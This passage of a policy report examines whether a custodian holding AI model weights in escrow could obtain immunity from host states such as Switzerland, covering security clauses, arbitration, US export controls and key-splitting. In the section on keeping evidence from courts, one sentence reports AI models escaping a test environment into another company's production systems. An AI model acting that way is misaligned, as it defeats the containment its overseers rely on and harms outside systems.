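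This clause could become the main weakness in an escrow agent's protection, even though it has probably never caused the Global Fund any trouble. Switzerland has little reason to regard a fund for medicines as a threat, but it might think differently about AI weights that could help someone attack its power grid or banks. If a beneficiary became hostile, or intelligence officials suspected that someone was about to steal the weights, the government could invoke the clause to block a transfer or remove the drives.

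The agent could cite the ICRC as a precedent for asking Switzerland to leave the clause out, but the ICRC's position is unusual, and the agent would have a better chance of narrowing the clause. For example, the government could keep the power to guard the building, cut its network connection for 72 hours or evacuate the staff, but promise not to open, copy or remove a deposit. The government could then respond to an attack or a suspected theft without obtaining the model.

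A host can also set an end date when it makes the grant. Article 5 of the Host State Act allows this, and a cautious government might offer a new kind of custodian five years. It could then decline to renew without giving notice or accusing anyone of abuse, and in the final year it could ask for changes that it would have had little chance of obtaining before. A release due shortly after the end date would be particularly insecure. The agent should therefore ask for the grant to renew automatically unless the host objects at least two years before it ends.

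Parliament could make a release illegal without changing the agreement, for instance by requiring a licence for every export of advanced weights. Immunity protects an organisation from courts and police, but its staff must still obey the law. The Global Fund's agreement explicitly requires everyone who benefits from it to respect Swiss law. If the agent released the weights without a licence, the government could call this an abuse and begin to revoke its immunity.

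If the agreement itself exempted releases from export restrictions, the new law would conflict with it. Swiss courts usually apply a treaty over a conflicting statute, but since the Federal Supreme Court's *Schubert* decision of 1973, they have made an exception where parliament knowingly departed from the treaty. A later treaty on AI exports could have a similar effect to such a statute, since the agreement with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, like the Afghan Fund's, does not affect Switzerland's international obligations. American law gives an agent still less protection, because a designated organisation's immunity comes from a statute that Congress can amend.

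Finally, a host may have power over the organisation as a legal entity. The legal blog Jus Cogens (2006) noted that the Swiss federal authority for foundations supervised the Global Fund, whose headquarters agreement was by then more than a year old. Under the Swiss Civil Code, the supervisory authority checks that a foundation uses its assets for its stated purpose and can dissolve a foundation whose purpose has become unlawful.

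An agent with full immunity could object that an order from the supervisory authority counts as legal process. The Global Fund could also cite Article 2 of its agreement, which guarantees its independence. But this guarantee may not help much if the foundation ceases to exist. A law that banned the private storage of advanced weights might allow the authority to dissolve the agent and appoint a liquidator, who would represent it and could waive its immunity.

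An association is less exposed than a foundation. It has no comparable supervisor, and its opponents would need a court to dissolve it, a kind of proceeding that immunity is supposed to stop. A foundation could ask the host state to agree that nobody may dissolve it or replace its board while it holds a deposit.

### What hosts have done

American presidents have revoked designations, but apparently not to punish an organisation. The U.S. Code lists 11 revocations between 1949 and 2005, while more than 80 designations remain. Four of the 11 organisations lost their status in the same order that gave it to a successor. In 2005, for example, George W. Bush transferred the Organization of African Unity's designation to the African Union. The other seven include two refugee agencies from the 1940s and the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a military alliance that dissolved in 1977, a few months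 before Jimmy Carter revoked its designation.

Presidents have not even removed every defunct body from the list, which still includes the commission that prepared the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

Leaving an organisation does not automatically end its designation either. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, at the end of 1984 and again at the end of 2018, but the Code still lists UNESCO as designated under a 1947 order. The World Health Organization also remains on the list, although President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it in January 2025.

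In a more recent case, Trump ordered the government in January 2026 to leave 66 bodies, including IUCN. The Code's list records no revocation of IUCN's designation, but the list is slow to include new orders, so this is not conclusive. Even if the designation still stands, a president who has left an organisation has less reason to preserve its immunity.

The clearest recent Swiss example of termination is the agreement with SITA, a telecommunications company for the airline industry. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et la Société internationale de télécommunications* (1992) exempted the company from most taxes and its foreign staff from income tax and Swiss social insurance. It did not give SITA immunity from lawsuits or make its archives inviolable.

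The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs noted in July 2024 that Switzerland's agreement with SITA would end on 30 June 2025. If the parties followed the two-year notice rule, one of them must have given notice by mid-2023. The ministry did not say which one or why, and SITA had the same right to terminate as Switzerland. The case shows that these agreements do end, but it isn't evidence that Switzerland chose to withdraw protection from a beneficiary.

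All the other bodies on the 2024 list were still there when the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs updated it in February 2026. The new list even includes an association of iron ore exporters and a trade information agency that are no longer active, and Airports Council International, which has moved its headquarters to Montreal. Like the United States, Switzerland seems to leave an agreement in place unless somebody has a reason to end it.

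Saudi Arabia, Austria and Spain created KAICIID, a centre for dialogue between religions, by treaty and gave it a seat in Vienna. In June 2019, after years of criticism of Saudi Arabia's human rights record, the Austrian parliament asked the government to leave the treaty and end the centre's presence in the country. KAICIID stayed in Vienna until 2022, when it moved to Lisbon.

KAICIID's founding treaty did not protect it from a change in Austrian politics, and a private escrow agent would have no such treaty. KAICIID did have time to find another host, where it could continue its work. An escrow agent might not have time to move, because a host that objected to a planned release would want to act before the weights left the country.

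These cases suggest that hosts rarely withdraw immunity to harm an organisation. They are weaker evidence about how a host would treat a custodian of AI weights, because none of the organisations held something that the host badly wanted for itself or was determined to keep from another country.

### Reputation and other governments

A host that broke its promise to one organisation would worry the others. This matters particularly to Switzerland, which has headquarters agreements with 28 organisations and secretariats, according to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Les 46 organisations et secrétariats en Suisse* (2025). The Swiss Federal Council has asked parliament for 130.4 million francs to maintain the country's position as a host from 2026 to 2029. It also wants an interest-free loan of 78 million francs for the foundation that provides buildings for international organisations. A police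 raid on an immune organisation in Geneva would undermine that investment.

Concern for its reputation is less likely to deter a host from secret copying, because nobody can blame a host for an intrusion they never discover. It may also fail as a deterrent if other organisations regard the custodian as a special case. If Switzerland seized a dangerous AI model, the World Health Organization would have little reason to leave Geneva, especially if its largest member states had asked for the seizure.

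Other governments can protest, but they may have no legal claim, because the only parties to a status agreement with a private body are the host state and that body. If Switzerland blocked a release to Kenya, for example, Kenya would have to rely on the escrow agent to bring a case.

An agent could reduce this weakness by asking the host to exchange letters with each beneficiary government. The letters would repeat the host's promise not to interfere and let the beneficiary start arbitration itself, so the host would have to consider its relations with several countries before interfering. Austrian law already allows something similar for bodies in which other states take part. A host might still refuse to take on so many obligations.

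### After an agreement ends

Luxembourg accepted one duty that continues after termination. Under Article 26, it may hand over the ICRC's archives, equipment and licences only to the ICRC's authorised representative. If it cannot identify that representative, it must protect these items as well as it protects its own archives and give them only to a legal representative of the ICRC. The ICRC's 1993 agreement with Switzerland and the Global Fund's 2004 agreement contain no similar provision.

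This duty would prevent Luxembourg from giving a deposit to the developer or a creditor. It is less clear that the duty would stop Luxembourg itself from accessing the deposit. The article sets no deadline for the handover and does not expressly keep the archives immune from searches until then. A state can also read its own archives, so a promise to protect the ICRC's files as it protects its own offers more security against outsiders than against the host.

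An escrow agent should ask for all its immunities to continue until it has removed every deposit and confirmed this in writing. Staff would need lasting protection for their past work, because otherwise a prosecutor could wait for the agreement to end and then question an engineer about an earlier release. The arbitration clause should also continue, since a dispute over the handover might arise only after the rest of the agreement has ended.

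### Whether arbitration could prevent a seizure

All the Swiss and Luxembourg agreements in the table provide for three arbitrators, whose decision binds both parties. Each side names one, and if they cannot agree on the third, an outsider chooses. That outsider is the president of the International Court of Justice for the ICRC and the Global Fund, and the president of Switzerland's highest court for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The ICRC and the Global Fund are better placed because the president of the International Court of Justice is further removed from the Swiss government.

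The Global Fund can probably challenge a security measure in this way. Article 29 covers any dispute about the interpretation or application of the agreement, with no exception for Article 27. The arbitrators could therefore decide whether a precaution was necessary, though they might be reluctant to question a government's judgement about its own security.

Arbitration would be slow. The parties must first try to negotiate, then appoint arbitrators, who have to settle their own procedure before they hear the case. None of the agreements sets a deadline for the award or provides for an emergency arbitrator. A request for arbitration also does not oblige the host to stop what it is doing, so police could copy a drive in an afternoon, months before the first hearing.

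A two-year notice period would allow enough time for a ruling, but arbitration would be of little use against a host that gives proper notice, because that host is exercising a right. Arbitration is most likely to help in disputes that last for months, such as those over a continuing ban on a transfer or a contested accusation of abuse. Even then, the beneficiary might win only after the model had lost much of its value.

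In a new agreement, the parties could appoint an emergency arbitrator in advance, with the power to rule within 48 hours, and the host could promise to leave the deposit untouched until the ruling. These terms would help if the host government wanted to respect the agreement but disagreed about its meaning, although they would not stop a government that had already decided to break it.

Encryption would give the arbitrators more time. If the agent kept the decryption key outside the host country, the police could seize the drive but could not run the model. The tribunal might then order the drive's return before the host had gained anything from it. The agent would also need an encrypted copy in another country, because otherwise the host could still prevent the release by keeping the drive.

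## Whether an escrow agent for AI weights could qualify

An escrow agent with this kind of protection is still hypothetical. No published proposal seems to give a custodian of AI weights a legal form, let alone immunity, although people working on AI governance have suggested many parts of such an arrangement.

### What others have proposed

Some of these suggestions come from work on benefit sharing, or efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access and profits. Weight escrow would share access and add a guarantee. But it could conflict with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, which the *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* includes among its three pillars, because releasing a powerful model's weights spreads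 all of its capabilities.

Access to AI could also persuade states to sign a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to offer AI resources and technology to countries that join one. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, thinks most countries will reject binding limits on the most dangerous systems unless they get access in return. He would provide it through open models that countries can adapt, regional computing centres, and public funding for models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

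Open models need no custodian, since anyone can download a copy and no government can recall it. However, they are less capable than the best closed models, so escrow is worthwhile only for a country that needs the better model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, tested with safeguards off, averaged 28.5.

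Other proposals would have countries build a model together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other countries outside the United States and China could pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. Uppsala University (2026) argues that such a partnership would guarantee its members access to its own models. Members would not depend on a foreign company's deposit, but they would have to wait for the partnership to produce a comparable model.

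The licensed local holders in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* could adapt the model and offer access to it, but they would be ordinary custodians under their own governments' laws.

*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes escrow, but for chips and other assets, which the United States would forfeit if it used powerful AI to overrun its rivals. In one version, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. This works only if the host country has power over the building that holds the chips, and immunity would take that power away. Chip escrow would therefore need the host to withhold the immunity that weight escrow would need.

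Several technical proposals would have hardware do part of the custodian's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with a processor that can enforce rules about their use, which a group of states could set. Weights could leave a chip only in encrypted form, and only other specified chips could decrypt them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using such chips to share a model with other states so that nobody could take it back. *AI Security Priorities* describes hardware-enforced custody as a possible basis for verifiable commitments about access.

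*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to describing an institution that controls weights. Chips would encrypt a model during training, and nobody could use it outside authorised environments until an oversight body granted the key. The scheme is meant to slow the spread of models, whereas an escrow agent has to ensure that a release happens. But like an escrow agent, the oversight body would need protection from its host state, whose police could search its offices for the keys.

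### Four possible applicants

The table applies the main Swiss and American tests to four kinds of escrow agent. The Swiss tests are for an "other international body", the most likely category for a new foundation, under Article 14 of the Host State Act.

| Test | Commercial escrow company | Swiss foundation set up by AI developers | Foundation with governments on its board | Foundation with an intergovernmental mandate |
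|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: non-profit purpose of international utility | Fail: it earns profits for its owners | Doubt: it may mainly serve its founders | Pass, if its statutes commit its assets to a public purpose | Pass, on the same condition |
| Switzerland: tasks that normally belong to states, done with states | Fail: it sells a service to companies | Fail, unless governments ask it to do the work | Doubt: board seats prove cooperation, but not that the task belongs to states | Pass, if the mandate describes a task of states |
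| Switzerland: key role and wide recognition | Fail: customers are not enough | Fail at first: famous founders are no substitute for recognition by states | Doubt: it depends on which governments join and how many | Probable pass, if many states support the mandate |
| Switzerland: special interest in hosting it | Doubt: it brings jobs but little political benefit | Doubt: it brings prestige but could look like a favour to foreign companies | Probable pass, especially if Switzerland joins | Probable pass, unless the United States objects strongly |
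| United States: public international organisation | Fail | Fail | Doubt: the Global Fund had such a board and still needed its own statute | Doubt: Congress has not defined "public" |
| United States: participation under a treaty or statute | Fail | Fail | Fail, until Congress authorises or funds it | Fail, until Congress authorises or funds it |

The mandated foundation has the best chance in Switzerland. It might even qualify as an international institution if it gave the participating governments a general assembly. In the United States, both government-backed foundations would be safest with a statute that names them, as the Global Fund has.

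### Public purpose and state tasks

Charging depositors fees would not disqualify a foundation, but one set up by developers might have trouble showing that its purpose is public. Developers might create an escrow agent mainly because foreign governments will buy more of their services if a copy of the model is in Geneva. If the foundation's statutes refer to protecting intellectual property, the Swiss government could reasonably conclude that it exists to benefit its founders. A purpose such as keeping essential AI services running in countries that depend on foreign models would be more convincing, particularly if any developer could make a deposit. The Medicines Patent Pool also handles companies' intellectual property, and it still obtained an agreement with Switzerland.

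Ownership of the deposits could also be a problem, because one of the Swiss criteria is whether a body has irrevocably committed its assets to a public purpose. The weights will usually still belong to the developer. The foundation can commit its endowment and equipment, but if a developer can take back its model at any time, the foundation looks like a storage service. A fixed escrow term without a right of withdrawal would help and would also protect the beneficiary.

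It is harder to say whether escrow is normally a task of states. Private companies already keep source code in escrow for software customers, which suggests that it is not. But governments have long kept emergency reserves of food, fuel and medicine, and since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states to buy if political events cut off their normal supply. Woodward and Rogoyski add that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, which is clearly a task of states.

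Whether an escrow agent for AI weights could qualify probably depends on its customers. Holding a model for a bank is a commercial service, while holding one for a ministry looks more like keeping an emergency reserve. An applicant should therefore serve only governments and public bodies, at least at first, and get several governments to request the service in writing.

### Recognition and Swiss interest

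The states that would benefit from escrow may be more willing to recognize the agent than the states whose companies develop the models. Thirty governments that fear losing access might sign a declaration of support, and the Swiss test does not require the United States or China to be among them. Such a declaration might satisfy the Swiss government without bringing any American models into escrow. A declaration that the United States supported would be more useful, even with only ten signatures.

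Switzerland has its own reasons to be interested in hosting an escrow agent in Geneva, which might improve Swiss access to AI and the city's standing among international organisations. The January 2025 American export rule gave preferential access to advanced chips to eighteen close allies, but not to Switzerland.

But the United States could penalise a country for hosting the agent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a new American rule requires licences to send certain advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and lets the Commerce Department add more countries. The United States could threaten to add Switzerland. An escrow agent might need Switzerland to protect it from the United States, which is a much greater favour than taking in the Afghan reserves, because that helped the United States.

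### Recognition before deposits

The Swiss government wants to see wide recognition and a key role before it grants immunity. A new escrow agent with no deposits will struggle to show either, and a careful developer will not deposit a model until the immunity is in force.

The Global Fund could start work without immunity because governments had already endorsed it and promised money. If a court had seized some of its grants, donors could have replaced them. A developer cannot undo a leak of its weights, so it has more reason to wait until the escrow agent has immunity before depositing them.

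Developers and beneficiary governments could sign escrow contracts that take effect only once the agent has immunity. The agent could show the signed contracts to the Swiss government as evidence of demand. A developer might sign just for the publicity and withdraw later, so the contracts should make withdrawal expensive.

A time-limited grant of immunity would be a smaller commitment for a cautious Swiss government, and the agent could use the time to prove itself by holding the weights of older models. Until it had a longer agreement, it should accept only deposits whose escrow terms end well before the immunity does.

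Hosting would be quicker if a suitable organisation agreed. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency headquartered in Geneva, already works on AI standards. But the United States and China are both members, so hosting there would suit only a trial with models that neither government minds sharing.

Conditional contracts seem the best place to start because nobody has to risk a model. They would also show early whether developers are willing to deposit anything useful.

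### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has had no published export classification specifically for AI weights since the November 2026 rule. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms that the rule is in effect. According to National Law Review, the rule also removed a related provision on products made abroad.

The department can still control a particular company's models by sending it a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Depositing an American model's weights in Geneva would be an export, and releasing them from Geneva to Kenya would be a re-export, so a similar letter could cover both.

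An escrow agent might not know about such a letter until it affected a deposit. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the June order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 became available abroad again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in late July.

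The letter's legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a military intelligence rule that applies to particular countries, including China and Russia. Using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide was unprecedented, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Harvard Law Review discusses the objection that answering a prompt from abroad may not be an export, but an escrow agent could not use it because the agent's deposits are the weights themselves.

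If the department sent a letter after an American developer had deposited its weights in Geneva, Swiss immunity would stop a Swiss court from enforcing the letter, and the agent could go ahead with the release. The United States could then punish the developer, impose sanctions on the agent, or both. A developer that foresaw this would probably insist on a clause making every release subject to American export law, which would give the US government a veto despite the Swiss immunity.

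The parties could reduce this risk by applying for a licence before the deposit. The application would name the beneficiary and the events that trigger a release, so the government would have to raise its objections early. But a government can withdraw a licence, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out. Escrow of American models can therefore protect a beneficiary well against the developer's bankruptcy or a commercial dispute, but only weakly against a determined US government.

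American rules on chips could also make a release useless. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fit on a single drive, but running the model for a whole country takes a data centre full of advanced chips. If the beneficiary were Brazil, the United States could allow the release of the weights and then refuse a licence for the chips. Before relying on escrow, a beneficiary should have the necessary chips or arrange to use a data centre in a country that has them.

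American controls can still apply to chips that are already abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule covers foreign data centre operators, including those that had no part in importing the chips. Operators need a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule would not affect an escrow agent that only stored weights, but it could affect one that also ran models for such companies.

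### The host's security, and staff and suppliers

A host would have good reason to insist on a security clause. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If someone stole such a model from Geneva, Swiss companies and government offices could be among the first targets. The agent is therefore more likely to persuade Switzerland to narrow the clause than to omit it.

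Swiss immunity does not protect staff from other governments. An American engineer in Geneva remains subject to US sanctions and export law, and an engineer of any nationality may have family or savings in the United States. The agent should prefer key-holders with few such ties, but this would exclude many people with experience of frontier models.

Sanctions could also cut off the agent's banks and suppliers. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, although the Court is a treaty organisation with immunity in the Netherlands. An agent set up as a private foundation could expect no better treatment, so it should keep a reserve of cash and spare equipment and be able to complete a release without help from an American software or cloud company.

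### Keeping evidence from courts

Developers could misuse the agent's immunity to hide evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigator of such an incident might need to run the exact model version involved. If the developer had deposited that version in Geneva and deleted its own copy, the only remaining copy would be in an inviolable archive.

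A court in the developer's home country could order the developer to ask for the model back, but the ban on withdrawal that protects the beneficiary would also help the developer resist that order.

The agent can avoid most of this problem by accepting only duplicates. The developer would promise to keep an identical copy within reach of its home courts for a fixed period, such as ten years. The agent would record a cryptographic hash of each deposit, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A court could then check whether the developer's copy matched. The agent should also refuse emails, training records and logs, except technical documents that a beneficiary needs to run the model.

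The developer might still lose or delete its copy, so the contract should allow a court-appointed expert to test the deposit at the agent's site without taking a copy. The developer should consent to this when it makes the deposit, since it may have good reason to refuse later. Testing would be expensive if the agent had to rent secure computing power, and the developer should pay because it broke its promise.

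Without such rules, the agent would give courts and regulators a good argument against granting immunity to any weight custodian.

### Whether states would allow it

A government that regards frontier models as strategic assets will not want a foreign foundation to control a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that several leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. A government that wants to approve each customer is unlikely to let a board in Geneva decide the timing of a release. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes its own escrow proposals as far outside current national security policy and says the United States would be very unlikely to agree to them today.

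However, states have let sensitive assets out of their immediate control when it suited them. The United States allowed the transfer of $3.5 billion in Afghan reserves to Switzerland, and governments at war let the ICRC visit their prisoners and keep what it learns confidential. Countries that sell nuclear fuel accepted the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, partly because a reliable supply gives other countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

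Letting an independent escrow agent hold the newest model's weights would be a larger concession than states made in any of these cases. An American trustee can veto payments from the Afghan Fund, reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before anyone can use it in a weapon, and the ICRC does not hold any government's military technology.

Escrow could still serve American interests. The full benefit-sharing report, published by GovAI, notes that powerful states may support sharing to advance their own economic and security interests. At the June 2026 G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that a power to switch off models overnight would also hurt the American companies that sell them. According to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Fewer allies might switch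 to Chinese models if they could count on keeping an American one.

Which argument prevails will probably depend on the model's age. In May 2026, the US government's AI evaluation centre judged the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. Once an American model is that old, rivals can download something similar, so the United States loses little by handing over a copy. The beneficiary also gains less, but a tax office or hospital that has built its software around one model would still value being able to keep running it. Escrow that keeps existing services running therefore seems much more achievable than guaranteed access to frontier models.

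### Protection against withdrawal

An escrow agent can use technical and contractual measures to limit what one host can do. Each of them has a cost.

If the agent keeps copies in several host states, no single host can prevent a release by seizing a drive. But the agent then needs an agreement, a secure site and trusted staff in each country, and the depositor has more sites to worry about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights in a small number of places so that inspectors can monitor how people use them. Two or three encrypted copies seem a reasonable compromise, with no decryption key stored at the same site as a copy it can unlock.

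The agent can also divide the decryption key among several countries. A standard technique called secret sharing splits a key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. If each piece is in a different country, *k* countries would have to cooperate to open the model, and they would also need the encrypted file. Blocking a release would take *n* − *k* + 1 countries, because withholding that many pieces would leave only *k* − 1.

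| Pieces needed to rebuild the key | Countries needed to open the model | Countries needed to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of countries, anything that makes theft harder makes blocking easier by the same amount. A developer will tend to prefer four of five and a beneficiary two of five, so three of five is a natural compromise.

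The calculation assumes the countries act independently, but five close allies might all give in to the same request from Washington. A more varied group would be harder to pressure, but developers might not trust all its members. The agent would also need legal protection for its key-holders in five countries and regular drills to make sure they can act in time. If accidents destroyed three of the five pieces, nobody could open the deposit, and the developer would have to supply it again.

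The escrow agent could also release the model automatically when the host gives notice to end the agreement, so that the host couldn't use the notice period to wait until the model was outdated. But a beneficiary that wanted the model early could then press the host to give notice. The developer would lose control of the model without having done anything wrong, and its government would probably refuse an export licence for a deposit on such terms. The host might also call the automatic release an abuse of its immunity.

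Automatic deletion would reassure the developer, but a government could then stop a release by persuading the host to give notice, and the beneficiary would lose the model.

It would be safer if notice of termination triggered a transfer of the weights to a second host and left the conditions for release unchanged. Neither the developer nor the beneficiary would then gain by provoking a termination. The agent would have to maintain a second agreement and site that it might never use, and obtain any export licence needed for the transfer in advance. The arrangement would fail if the host seized the drives without warning instead of giving notice as agreed.
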